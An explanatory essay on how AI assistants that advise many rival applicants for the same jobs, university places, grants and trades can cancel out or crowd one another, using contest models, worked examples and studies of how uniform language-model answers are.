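# AI assistants that advise rivals for the same jobs, places, grants and trades

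## When rivals ask the same assistant for help

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions and drafts text for anyone who asks. Very large numbers of people use the same few assistants, and some of those people are competing for the same job, university place, grant or trade. Advice that improves one of these rival users' chances can worsen another's. The provider, the company or public body that runs the assistant, decides how it advises all of them.

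### One hundred applicants, ten places

Suppose 100 people with similar records apply to a training scheme with 10 places. The selector (the employer, university, funder or other body that chooses among the rivals) will fill all 10, so each applicant has a 10% chance. One applicant writes a carefully tailored cover letter with an assistant's help. The selector takes the letter as evidence of a keen and capable candidate, and the applicant's chance rises to about 20%. The letter is a signal, meaning something that a selector reads as evidence of quality.

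The assistant cannot do the same for all 100 applicants. If each had a 20% chance, there would be 20 winners on average, but there are only 10 places. The average chance stays at 10% however good the letters become.

When several but not all of the 100 applicants take the advice, each applicant's chance of winning one of the 10 places depends on how the selector reacts. A simple assumption is that an advised applicant is always twice as likely to win a place as an unadvised one. If n applicants take the advice, each unadvised applicant has a chance of 10/(100 + n), and each advised applicant has twice that.

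| Applicants who take the advice | Chance of each advised applicant | Chance of each other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 99 | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | – |

When a single applicant takes the advice, that applicant gains 9.8 percentage points and the other 99 together lose the same amount, about a tenth of a point each. This is a zero-sum contest, in which the total prize is fixed, so whatever one rival gains the others lose. The loss to the other 99 is a spillover, an effect of helping one person that falls on somebody else. None of the 99 would notice so small a loss, but the losses add up as more applicants ask for help. Once 99 applicants have help, the remaining one has half the chance they started with.

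That last applicant has good reason to ask the assistant too, since doing so raises their chance from 5% back to 10%. Once all 100 use it, anyone who stops drops to 5%. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can do better by changing only their own. Each applicant now has the same chance as before anyone used the assistant, but has spent an evening on the letter.

The factor of two is invented for the example, but there is some field evidence for the general pattern. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a paper on New York City's high school admissions, reports that Altmann and colleagues gave online job-search advice at scale and found that the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received it. A hiring executive named Chait told Fortune (2025) that AI tools produce cover letters and résumés so alike that recruiters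 can no longer tell applicants apart. This is one executive's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the bottom row of the table.

### Real contests and real users

Some real contests come close to ten places per hundred applicants. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships are European Union grants for researchers who already have a doctorate. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that the 2025 call funded 1,610 of 16,836 eligible proposals, a success rate of 9.6%. Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* put the previous year's rate at 16.6%. Between the two calls, the number of proposals rose by nearly 65% while the budget fell from €417 million to €404 million. These figures don't measure how much of the rise, if any, came from AI. The average chance of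 success depends little on the quality of the applications, because with far more applicants and a roughly constant budget, the average applicant was bound to do worse.

Graduate jobs in the UK are more crowded still. Employers there have been receiving an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy, up from 86 in 2022/3, according to Prospects Luminate. *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026), also from Prospects Luminate, reports that 73% of about 5,000 students and graduates surveyed had used AI at some point in the application process, and 46% had used it to write a CV or cover letter. In *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment*, Rea (2026) notes that respondents who thought employers always used AI were substantially more likely to use it in their own applications, and suspects a self-reinforcing cycle.

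China's big internet platforms now run free assistants that help students explore their higher education options. In the UK, 48% of the 3,840 AI users surveyed by UCAS, the national admissions service, had used AI for this (*The Role of AI in Student Decision Making*, 2026). Many of their questions were factual, about entry requirements or course rankings. One girl of 16 or 17, however, had asked a chatbot to tell her where to apply, based on everything it knew about her. Other applicants with similar grades and interests may be making the same request in the same week. Only 10% of the AI users trusted AI with important decisions, so for most of them the advice probably shapes a shortlist more than a final choice.

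Neither survey counted how many direct rivals had used the same assistant. With so many users and so few popular assistants, some overlap is very likely, but its extent in any particular contest is unknown.

### Fixed prizes and fixed benefits

Help can be worthwhile even when the number of winners cannot rise, because the total benefit is not necessarily fixed.

Suppose a hospital laboratory and a school each have one vacancy, and there are two applicants, one who would thrive in the laboratory and one who would thrive in the school. Both applicants will get jobs even if bad information sends each to the wrong post, but good advice that sends each to the right one leaves them, their employers, the patients and the pupils better off.

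In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments with the French public employment service to compare rules for recommending vacancies to job seekers. In their model, a vacancy's value to a job seeker depends on how much the person would like the job and how likely an application is to succeed. A rule that uses only one of these factors recommends either attractive jobs the person will never get or jobs the person could get but does not much want. The rules that used both, along with past application behaviour, attracted more clicks and applications than the service's starting rules, and the best of them came close to the model's ideal ranking. Matching people to jobs better therefore brings gains, but their size for everyone together is less clear, because the researchers measured welfare only for job seekers and deliberately left out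 competition among them.

Grants support the same conclusion for a different reason. When an assistant helps a researcher find a flaw in an experiment before submitting the proposal, the field gets a better experiment for the same money if the proposal wins. A losing proposal can also help its author. ERA Portal Austria's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that 9,847 applicants in the 2025 fellowship call wrote excellent proposals that the budget could not cover, and that the Commission gave each of them a certificate to help them look for money elsewhere. The number of grants may also change over time. After a record 21,627 applications in the 2026 call, the Commission announced extra money for its fellowships and doctoral networks, enough for more than 700 additional researchers, according to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's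 *European Commission*.

Help that only makes a proposal read better, by contrast, can change which researchers win without changing what research gets done. In that case, the help is entirely zero-sum. An assistant asked to "improve my application" will often improve both the substance and the wording in one answer, such as by correcting the budget and making the opening paragraph warmer, so it is hard to say in advance how much of the help benefits anyone besides the applicant.

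### Why judging one conversation at a time misses the problem

Developers train and test assistants largely on single answers. Usually, human raters mark which of several candidate responses they prefer, and training then makes similar responses more likely. In *Position*, a paper on assistants and long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that this procedure aims to satisfy the current user and mostly fails to capture effects on other people and on groups. Companies examine those effects afterwards, if at all. The point applies easily to competition for scarce places, though that is not the paper's subject.

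In the example of the hundred applicants, a rater who reads any one conversation sees a clear, accurate and well-tailored letter and is right to mark it highly. All hundred conversations therefore earn high marks, but the applicants as a group are no more likely to get a place than before. This failure shows up only when someone compares the hundred letters, and the usual procedure doesn't assign anyone to do that.

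Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, build this limitation into a formal model. Each person in the model may consult an AI adviser before acting in a game with other people. The adviser's score is fixed when the conversation ends and depends only on the conversation and the facts of the world. The score can reflect accuracy, or the benefit the user could expect at the time, but not what the user then does, what the other players do or who comes out ahead.

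Checking what happened to users afterwards is an improvement, but the obvious method, comparing them with non-users, also fails. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants take the advice and the provider later compares the two groups. By the table, 13.3% of the advised and 6.7% of the unadvised win places, so the assistant appears to have doubled its users' chances. But everyone had a 10% chance before the assistant was available, so users gained only 3.3 percentage points, at the expense of the comparison group. If the provider trusted this apparent doubling and offered the advice to all 100, the advantage would disappear.

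Advice about where to apply has the same problem. The recommender built by Bied and colleagues ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker. They acknowledge that this may send many people to the same vacancy, which would change the hiring probabilities the ranking is based on. A person's top-ranked vacancy might be the best one for them if nobody else received the same recommendation. To account for other job seekers, the system would have to solve one large assignment problem for all of them, with a limit on how often it may recommend each vacancy.

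### What the assistant usually does not know

An assistant in the middle of a conversation seldom has the information needed to solve that larger problem. As Immorlica and colleagues observe, it usually sees little besides its own user's messages. The user may mention that the scheme has 10 places, and a web search may find last year's applicant numbers, but the assistant still won't know who the other rivals are, how many of them it is also advising, or what other assistants are telling the rest.

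The third gap is the hardest to close. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study a theoretical model in which a few AI systems advise large populations whose members interact. In any single encounter, people know which system advises them but not which one advises the other person, and the systems know no more than that. But every system in the model also knows what share of the population each of its competitors serves, which no assistant can count on knowing when a student asks about a cover letter. Shaki and colleagues present the work as a look ahead and make no claim about assistants now in use.

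A provider is better placed to notice rivals than the assistant is in any one conversation. If its privacy rules allow, it could in principle count how many users asked about the same scheme this month and compare the help they received. It would still miss rivals who use another company's product or ask a friend.

### Three policies and the steps towards a choice

A provider that takes the problem seriously has three broad policies available. The first is full help for all, which gives every applicant the best letter and recommendation the assistant can produce, regardless of who else has asked. The second is varied advice, which differs between similar users so that they do not all do the same thing. The assistant might direct some of the hundred towards a comparable scheme, or build their letters around different strengths. Recommendation systems that allow for crowding already exist,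 and *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* mentions one in use with French public employment services. The third is to decline or limit help, for instance by correcting spelling and explaining the rules of the scheme while leaving the letter to the applicant. A provider may well want different policies for different contests.

Someone who designs an assistant, or audits one, can work towards the choice in this order:

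1. Identify the contest. Establish what the prize is, who selects, whether the number of prizes can change, and whether applicants affect each other by crowding into the same option or by being ranked against one another.
2. Test whether similar rivals in fact receive the same advice, by asking the assistant on behalf of many made-up applicants and comparing the answers.
3. Measure what the advice does when few, many or all of the rivals follow it, and include the people who received none.
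4. Settle what the provider owes each user. Professions whose members advise competing clients have long had rules on this.
5. Choose among full help, varied advice and limited help for that contest, and repeat the measurements later, since applicants and selectors will both adjust to whatever the assistant does.

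## Identifying the kind of contest

The first step is to find out what happens when every rival gets the same help. In an effort contest, a selector compares rivals with each other, so an equal improvement by all leaves everyone's chances unchanged. The hundred applicants for ten places on the training scheme were in this kind of contest, and each still had a 10% chance after everyone's letters improved. In a crowding contest, rivals choose where to compete and do worse when many choose the same option. If an adviser sends everyone to the same option, places that somebody would gladly have taken may go unfilled elsewhere. The adviser can prevent this by sending people to different places, but varying the applicants' letters would not add places to the training scheme.

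### Sorting jobs, admissions, grants and trades

Some apparent contests are not contests. A driving examiner passes everyone who meets the standard, so one learner's good lesson doesn't reduce the other learners' chances. Where places are limited, there is crowding if people can choose among several options and each option becomes less promising as more people choose it. Economists call the resulting fall in each person's chance congestion. Entrants are in an effort contest if the selector ranks them against each other.

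Often the answer to both questions is yes. A school leaver decides where to apply and then writes a personal statement, and the two steps need different kinds of help. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) models the same two stages on online platforms where workers compete to design a logo or solve a programming problem. Each worker first chooses which contests to enter and then, knowing who else has entered, decides how much effort to make.

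| Prize | Where rivals can crowd | Where a selector compares them | What could grow if everyone had help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Choice of vacancies | CV, letter, test, interview | Fit between people and posts |
| University place | Choice of courses | Grades, personal statement | Fit between students and courses |
| Grant | Choice of funder and topic | Panel's ranking of proposals | Quality of the research |
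| Trade | Choice of what to buy or sell | Bids for a single item | Number of deals that suit both sides |

The word "trades" covers several situations. If an assistant recommends the same thinly traded share to thousands of people, their orders push up the price and the later buyers pay more, which is crowding. Bidders for a house are more like job applicants, since the seller compares their offers. But only the winning bidder pays, and the money goes to the seller, whereas the evening a rejected applicant spent on a cover letter is lost. When two users bargain with each other, each is the other's only rival over the price.

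How much the sorting matters also depends on whether the help changes anything besides the selector's ranking, and on which rivals can get the help. Both questions are easier to answer with the two basic models.

### Effort contests

The standard model of an effort contest is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each rival's chance of winning is their own effort divided by the total, so someone who supplies a third of the effort has a one-in-three chance. Effort, which losers don't get back, can mean hours of work, money spent on coaching or anything else that impresses the selector.

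Let V be the value of the prize, n the number of rivals and c the cost of one unit of effort. If one rival makes effort x and the others together make effort R, that rival expects to gain

V × x/(x + R) − c × x.

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate R/(x + R)², and so is worth V × R/(x + R)² per unit. It costs c per unit. The rival should keep adding effort until the two are equal:

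V × R/(x + R)² = c.

If all the rivals are alike, they all choose the same x. The others' effort R is then (n−1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

x = V(n−1)/(cn²).

This is the equilibrium effort, which appears in both Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* and Myers (2022), *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, which applies it to scientists seeking funds. Multiplying it by the number of rivals, n, and the cost per unit of effort, c, gives total spending of V(n−1)/n, which doesn't depend on c. If help halves the cost of effort, each rival makes twice the effort and spends the same amount as before. Each has a 1/n chance of the prize and, after the cost of effort, expects to be V/n² better off than by not competing.

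Two rivals, Ana and Ben, compete for a prize worth 900 to either of them, and each unit of effort costs them 1. Both make 225 units of effort, so each has an even chance of the prize and expects a net gain of 450 − 225 = 225. If an assistant halves the cost of effort for Ana alone, Corchón's formula for rivals with unequal costs gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Both now spend 200 on effort, which leaves Ana with an expected net gain of 600 − 200 = 400 and Ben with 300 − 200 = 100.

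| Who has help | Effort (Ana, Ben) | Spending (Ana, Ben) | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 225, 225 | 225, 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Ana only | 400, 200 | 200, 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Both | 450, 450 | 225, 225 | 225 | 225 |

When both have help, the selector receives twice as much effort, but Ana and Ben are no better or worse off than before. If the assistant charges a fee, each is worse off by the full fee. They will probably still pay it. Ana gains 175 from having help when Ben has none and 125 when he has it too, so at any fee below 125 she does better by paying, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben. At a fee of 50, both pay and each ends up with 175, and neither can do better by cancelling alone.

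In the middle row, Ana and Ben together expect 500, up from 450, although the prize hasn't grown. The total rises because Ben, facing a stronger rival, has cut back, so the two of them waste less effort on competing. Even a contest for a fixed prize is therefore zero-sum only in the chances of winning it, since what the rivals have left after subtracting their effort can rise or fall in total.

The result that the cost of effort drops out depends on the Tullock model's property that only the proportions between efforts count, so doubling everyone's effort changes nobody's chances. It also depends on how help changes costs. In the model above, every unit of effort costs the same, but polishing usually gets harder as a letter improves. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that if the cost grows with the square of effort, the rivals spend half as much in total as they would at a constant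 unit cost. Ana and Ben would then spend 112.50 each and expect 337.50. An assistant that lowers the whole cost curve in proportion still changes nothing for them. But if it makes the twentieth revision cost no more than the first, it returns them to the constant-cost case, where each expects only 225, so both are worse off even though the help is free and equally available.

*Success functions in large contests* (2024) models large contests with many awards, some randomness in who wins, and costs that grow with the square of effort. Unlike in the Tullock model, total spending depends on how costly effort is, and by the paper's formula it doubles when that cost is halved. The Tullock result is therefore fairly favorable to an assistant that helps everyone equally in an effort contest, since contestants gain nothing but lose only the fee.

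### Crowding contests

As an example of crowding, suppose Ana and Ben can each apply to one of two schools, and each school has one seat. Both value a seat at the better school at 10 and a seat at the other at 6. If they apply to the same school, a coin toss decides who gets in, and the loser gets nothing.

Suppose two equally qualified applicants can each apply to only one of two schools, and each school has one seat. Both applicants value a seat at the better school at 10 and a seat at the other at 6. An assistant that considers either applicant alone will recommend the better school. If both follow this advice, each has an even chance of getting in, which is worth 5 on average, and the other school's seat stays empty. An applicant who learned what the other had been told would prefer to apply to the lesser school, where the only applicant is sure of a seat worth 6.

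If they can't find out, they do best independently by randomizing. Let p be the probability that each applies to the better school. Ana's average result from applying there is 10(1−p) + 5p, because Ben applies elsewhere with probability 1−p, and otherwise she has to toss for the seat. Her average from the lesser school is 6p + 3(1−p). In equilibrium these must be equal, or she would always choose the higher one. That gives p = 7/8 and an average of 5.625 each. Randomizing is only slightly better than identical advice, because both still apply to the better school about 77% of the time.

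Sending one applicant to each school fills both seats, and the two get 10 and 6. Even the applicant sent to the lesser school does better than the average of 5 from identical advice or 5.625 from randomizing. The advice is also an equilibrium, since that applicant would average only 5 by switching to the better school and tossing for the seat. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spread out like this without someone assigning the options in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*.

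This result depends on how much the lesser school is worth. If a seat there is worth only 4, the applicant sent there gets less than the 5 from competing for the better one and would do better to ignore the advice. The two applicants still get more in total by separating, 14 rather than 10, but one of them is now worse off. In this two-person case, separating benefits both only if the second-best option is worth more than half as much as the best. Anyone who plans to spread users across options needs to know whether it is, and whether the users themselves would agree.

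Prices and wages that can change help spread people across the available options. *Directed Search* (Wright, Kircher and colleagues, 2017) surveys models of markets in which sellers or employers announce their terms and people decide where to go. A restaurant has only so many tables, so diners weigh a good price against the chance of being turned away, and an employer with too few applicants can offer a higher wage. The better price or wage compensates people for a longer queue, and in many of these models the result is efficient. Even so, some sellers have more customers than they can serve while others have none. A university course with a set fee or a fellowship of a set amount can't adjust in this way, so crowding only lowers applicants' chances.

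### When crowding comes before effort

Combining the two models increases the loss from crowding. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose a school and, if they choose the same one, compete for its seat by writing, as in the Tullock model. If both choose the better school, each now expects a quarter of its value, 2.5, instead of the 5 they each expected with the coin toss. If they choose different schools, each gets a seat without competing. Good advice about where to apply therefore fills the second seat and spares them a contest, while help with the writing does neither if both get it.

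This matters for whoever sets the assistant's goals, because a selector or a platform may want applicants to compete. A client who runs a logo competition wants many good entries. Thach and colleagues therefore take total effort as the platform's objective and measure the workers' interests separately, as regret. A worker's regret is how much better they could have done in another contest, given where everybody else went. In the example, if both apply to the better school, each expects 2.5 and could have had 6 at the other school, so the regret is 3.5. A platform interested only in effort would still want both there. In tests on 1,000 artificial cases, Thach and colleagues' method found recommendations that kept effort high and regret low, so the two aims need not always clash. An auditor should still ask which aim the assistant is built to serve.

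Regret is also a useful check on advice in general. To calculate it, the auditor needs to know, or at least guess, where the other rivals went.

### Help that adds something

In the basic models, effort is useful only for winning. Real preparation often has other benefits, and when it does, an effort contest is not zero-sum.

Myers adds this to the Tullock model as a number, w, the benefit to society from each unit of effort that goes into a grant proposal, whether or not the proposal wins. A contest then does more good than a lottery for the grant if w is greater than c, the cost of each unit. Suppose w is 0.6 for Ana and Ben. Without help, they spend 450 on 450 units of effort, which bring society 270, so a lottery would be better. With help for both, they spend 450 on 900 units, which bring society 540, so the contest is better. Ana and Ben still expect 225 each, so all of the gain goes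 to other people. That is an odd result for an assistant that is supposed to work for Ana and Ben, but it is hardly a reason to refuse to help them.

The calculation assumes that each unit of effort stays as useful when the assistant makes it easier. If the assistant mainly produces smoother paragraphs, w falls along with c and the benefit disappears. The benefit therefore depends on what the effort in a given contest consists of, and for grants the evidence is mixed. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, start from the fact that a funder wants research, not proposals. In their model, writing a proposal sharpens scientists' ideas, which makes up for a third of the effort, and the rest is waste. When the funder can support only a few proposals, the waste can be as large as the scientific value of the research it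 funds. But they chose the one-third for illustration rather than estimating it from data.

Myers's survey of American professors is more encouraging. The 2,640 professors in the analysis expected to spend about seven hours a week raising funds. Those who planned to spend more time on it did not plan to spend less on research, once Myers allowed for the money they expected to bring in, whereas those who planned more teaching or administration clearly planned less research. One explanation is that writing a proposal is partly research. But these are professors' own forecasts, and only about 3% of the people invited completed the survey. The forecasts also concern proposals that scientists write themselves, and scientists may not sharpen their ideas as much when an assistant does the writing.

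Equal help can also destroy value by making it harder to choose well. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models hiring tests and grant competitions in which performance comes from two sorts of effort. Creative effort improves performance more for people with expertise, while routine effort improves it equally for everyone. AI makes routine effort more productive. While AI is weak, experts perform better and the selector can identify them. Once it is strong enough, all the candidates rely on routine effort alone, so their performance no longer depends on their ability and the selector can do no better than choose at random. The average candidate's chance is unchanged, but experts lose their advantage.

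Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 programs from competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Stronger contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones, but about the same amount of routine effort. The competitions all took place before ChatGPT, so they support the part of the theory about weak AI but don't test the collapse it predicts. The line between creative and routine effort is also less clear than the model requires. For example, spotting a confounding variable in a study design is creative work, and an assistant can do it for an expert or a novice.

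In crowding contests, the extra value comes mostly from matching people to places, as with the vacancies at the laboratory and the school. Even when Ana and Ben both prefer the same school, it helps to know how strongly each prefers it. Suppose both value the better school at 10, but Ben values the lesser one at 9 while Ana still values it at 6. Sending Ben to the lesser school yields 19 in total, and sending Ana there yields 16. An adviser who assigns them at random fills both seats but may get the lower total. Asking users how much they would enjoy each option is therefore worthwhile in a crowded market, as long as they have no reason to exaggerate. They will have a reason once they learn that admitting they like their second choice gets them sent there.

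### Help that reaches only some rivals

When only one rival has an assistant, the other loses in the effort contest but gains in the crowding contest. In the effort contest, helping only Ana raised her payoff from 225 to 400 and lowered Ben's by 125. In the crowding contest, suppose both plan to apply to the better school, where each has an expected payoff of 5, and the assistant warns only Ana. She switches to the lesser school and gets 6, which leaves Ben the better seat, worth 10. Ben gains 5 from the warning, while Ana gains only 1.

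A provider therefore has to identify the kind of contest before it can judge whether selective access is fair. Helping only a few rivals with their writing gives them a privilege at the others' expense, while warning a few that an option is crowded is closer to a public service.

Equal access does not guarantee equal results either. Suppose Ana already has a private tutor, so her effort costs half as much as Ben's, and she expects 400 while he expects 100. A free assistant that halves both their costs leaves the ratio unchanged, so they expect the same amounts as before. Ben catches up only if the assistant does more for him than for Ana, for instance by replacing a tutor he could never afford while adding little to hers. If their costs become equal, Ana's expected result falls to 225 and Ben's rises to 225, and they spend more in total than before because the contest is closer.

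### What the models leave out

So far the number of rivals has been fixed, but easier applications attract more applicants. Corchón assumes that people join a contest until entering is worth no more than the next best use of their time. In the Tullock model, that happens when V/n² equals the value of what they give up by entering. If the prize is 900 and entering takes time worth 9, ten people enter. If an assistant reduces the time needed to an amount worth 4, fifteen people enter, and each one's chance of winning falls from 10% to 6.7%.

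AI may have contributed to a rise in applications to the European Research Council. According to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which relays a report in Nature, the council's latest call for early-career researchers drew 7,710 applications, up from 4,807, for at most 373 grants. The expected success rate is about 4.8%, down from 8.8% a year earlier. AI has made application text easier to produce, but the council also opened the call to people up to ten years past their doctorate, rather than seven, and removed a two-year minimum. The figures do not separate the effects of AI from those of the rule changes. The pressure to submit more applications also predates chatbots. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" at the US National Science Foundation, where each researcher does best by submitting as many proposals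 as possible, although all might have the same chances with less work if everyone submitted fewer.

Real people also don't behave quite as an equilibrium requires. In laboratory effort contests, they usually spend more than the theory predicts, so the waste may be greater than the formulas imply. In crowding contests, the AI may be what departs from the equilibrium. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of one AI model choose repeatedly between two identical roads, where an even split would have given everyone a 60-minute journey. They told all the copies which road had been emptier the day before and warned them that other drivers might now switch to it. Nearly all the copies stayed on the crowded road, and their journeys averaged 95 minutes, while human groups given the same messages stayed close to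 an even split. An audit that calculates the equilibrium and assumes users will reach it could therefore be badly wrong.

The two-school example also has a gap, because it uses a coin toss where real selectors mostly choose by merit. If the better school prefers Ana, identical advice gives her a certain 10 and Ben nothing, so Ben should hear about the other school. He needs an honest estimate of his standing more than a random assignment. Most applicants can also apply to several places at once, which reduces the penalty for a crowded first choice but gives everyone more applications to handle.

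## Testing whether rivals get the same advice

In the two-school example, the assistant recommended the better school to both applicants. A real assistant might also give uniform advice, meaning the same or nearly the same advice to all users in a similar position, or its answers might vary enough for rivals to spread out without anyone planning it. To find out which, an auditor can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

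### An experiment with people and language models

Ballestero and colleagues ran such a test in November 2025 on 16 language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and 301 people in the United States. They asked 12 open questions, such as "please name a city in the world", in three versions. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the coordination version, subjects earned a reward only if their answer matched that of another randomly chosen subject, and in the divergence version, only if the two answers differed. People were paired with people and models with models. Each person took part in one version. Each model answered every question 50 times in every version, in separate conversations with no shared memory.

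The picking arm resembles an ordinary request for advice, in which the user doesn't mention any rivals. The divergence arm resembles a crowding contest.

The measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. If N answers include m₁ of one kind, m₂ of another and so on, it equals

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

For example, if a model names Tokyo 30 times out of 50 and Paris the other 20, the rate is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19)/(50 × 49), or 51%.

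| Who is paired | Picking | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models named Tokyo or Paris in 84% of their answers about cities, even with no reason to give the same answer. People's two most common answers, Paris and New York, made up only 25% of theirs.

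The models did respond to the reward for differing, and their written reasoning in that arm was mostly about finding an obscure answer. But copies of a model tend to find the same obscure answer. When asked for a letter of the alphabet that another model would not choose, the models picked q about a third of the time, while no letter got more than about 7% of people's answers. When they should have differed, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 11% of cases and copies of Gemma3-27B in 93%. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better.

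These figures don't transfer directly to career or admissions advice. A question about cities contains nothing about the person asking, and no city is a better answer than another. Recommendations to students could vary more because their grades and interests differ, or less if one course is plainly better than the rest.

### Identical programs and identical questions

Ballestero and colleagues also use a model to explain why copies do so badly. Two players each choose one of n options. Both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same, so their average payoff is 1 minus the agreement rate.

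Suppose there are 20 equally good courses. A player who picks one at random clashes with the other player 1 time in 20, whatever the other does. This guarantees an average payoff of 0.95, the most that any strategy can guarantee. Now suppose both players ask the same assistant in the same words, and the assistant is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same message. They get the same course every time, so their payoff is 0, the worst possible. If they had needed to agree, say on a place to meet, the same assistant would have given them the best possible result.

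Two users can get different advice because they use different programs, send different messages, or receive answers that vary by chance. The table shows the effect of using different programs. Agreement falls from 27% to 9% when differing is rewarded, but in the picking arm two different models still agree far more often than two people do. Rivals who use different assistants therefore get some protection, though less than they might expect.

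To vary the messages, the researchers told 14 of the models that they were playing for a person of a given age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, with the details copied from their human subjects. This moved the models' answers closer to people's, but the models were still much worse than people at giving different answers from each other. The details did not help two different models differ at all. Information about a user separates rivals only if it changes the recommendation. A person's age or job has little bearing on which color to name, but it should matter more in careers advice.

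To test the effect of randomness, the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The lowest temperature raised agreement in every arm of the experiment. The highest reduced it, but the drop was small enough that it could have been chance, and people were still better at differing than the models were. Telling a model that it was playing an exact copy of itself made little difference on average, although models without step-by-step reasoning improved.

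The most successful change was to have each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Agreement fell to 12% between copies of the same model and to 4% between different models. The models easily produced long lists, so the repetition in the main experiment did not come from a shortage of answers.

### Why the answers converge

The usual explanation for similarity between different companies' models is that they are trained in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, the common objective of predicting the next word, and similar fine-tuning methods. This is plausible, but companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate these causes.

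Repetition within one model has a better-documented cause. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 more than half the time. They also asked it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A every time, although it could state the 70/30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution. So an assistant told to spread users out by recommending one course to 70% of them and another to 30% may well recommend the first to everybody.

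Training a model to follow instructions appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the requested and actual proportions for OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap grew at each stage after the initial training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

Newer and larger models can have the same problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro also failed to sample reliably from simple distributions. But in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models produced four-digit PINs with a nearly uniform distribution. In the same paper, Kimi-k2.5 chose fairly evenly among 21 numbers in English but always gave the same answer in Chinese. A result for one model in one language is therefore weak evidence about other models or languages.

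### Similar answers to open questions

Other studies have looked for the same convergence in longer answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, repeating each request 50 times per model. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Identical texts score 1. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

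Two answers to the same question can score 0.8 without expressing the same idea, because they share a topic and much of its vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the models and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

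Counting how often the same idea recurs shows similarity more clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, so this figure is near the high end.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, included the human comparison that Jiang and colleagues lacked. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies, and measured how far apart the answers were within each group, with 0 meaning identical. In a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance was 0.459 between models and 0.738 between people. Instructions to be extremely creative raised the models' average to 0.576. On the other two tests, the averages were 0.534 for models and 0.835 for people, and 0.665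 for models and 0.819 for people. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user who sees only one model's answer has no reason to suspect that other models give similar ones.

It is unclear whether different companies' models are still converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on everyday requests. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures to 15 models from five developers and found that, on most of the measures that changed, models from different developers had grown further apart since 2024. On most measures, though, each model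 had become more repetitive, which matters more than the differences between developers when rivals all use the same popular assistant.

### Shared mistakes and favorite careers

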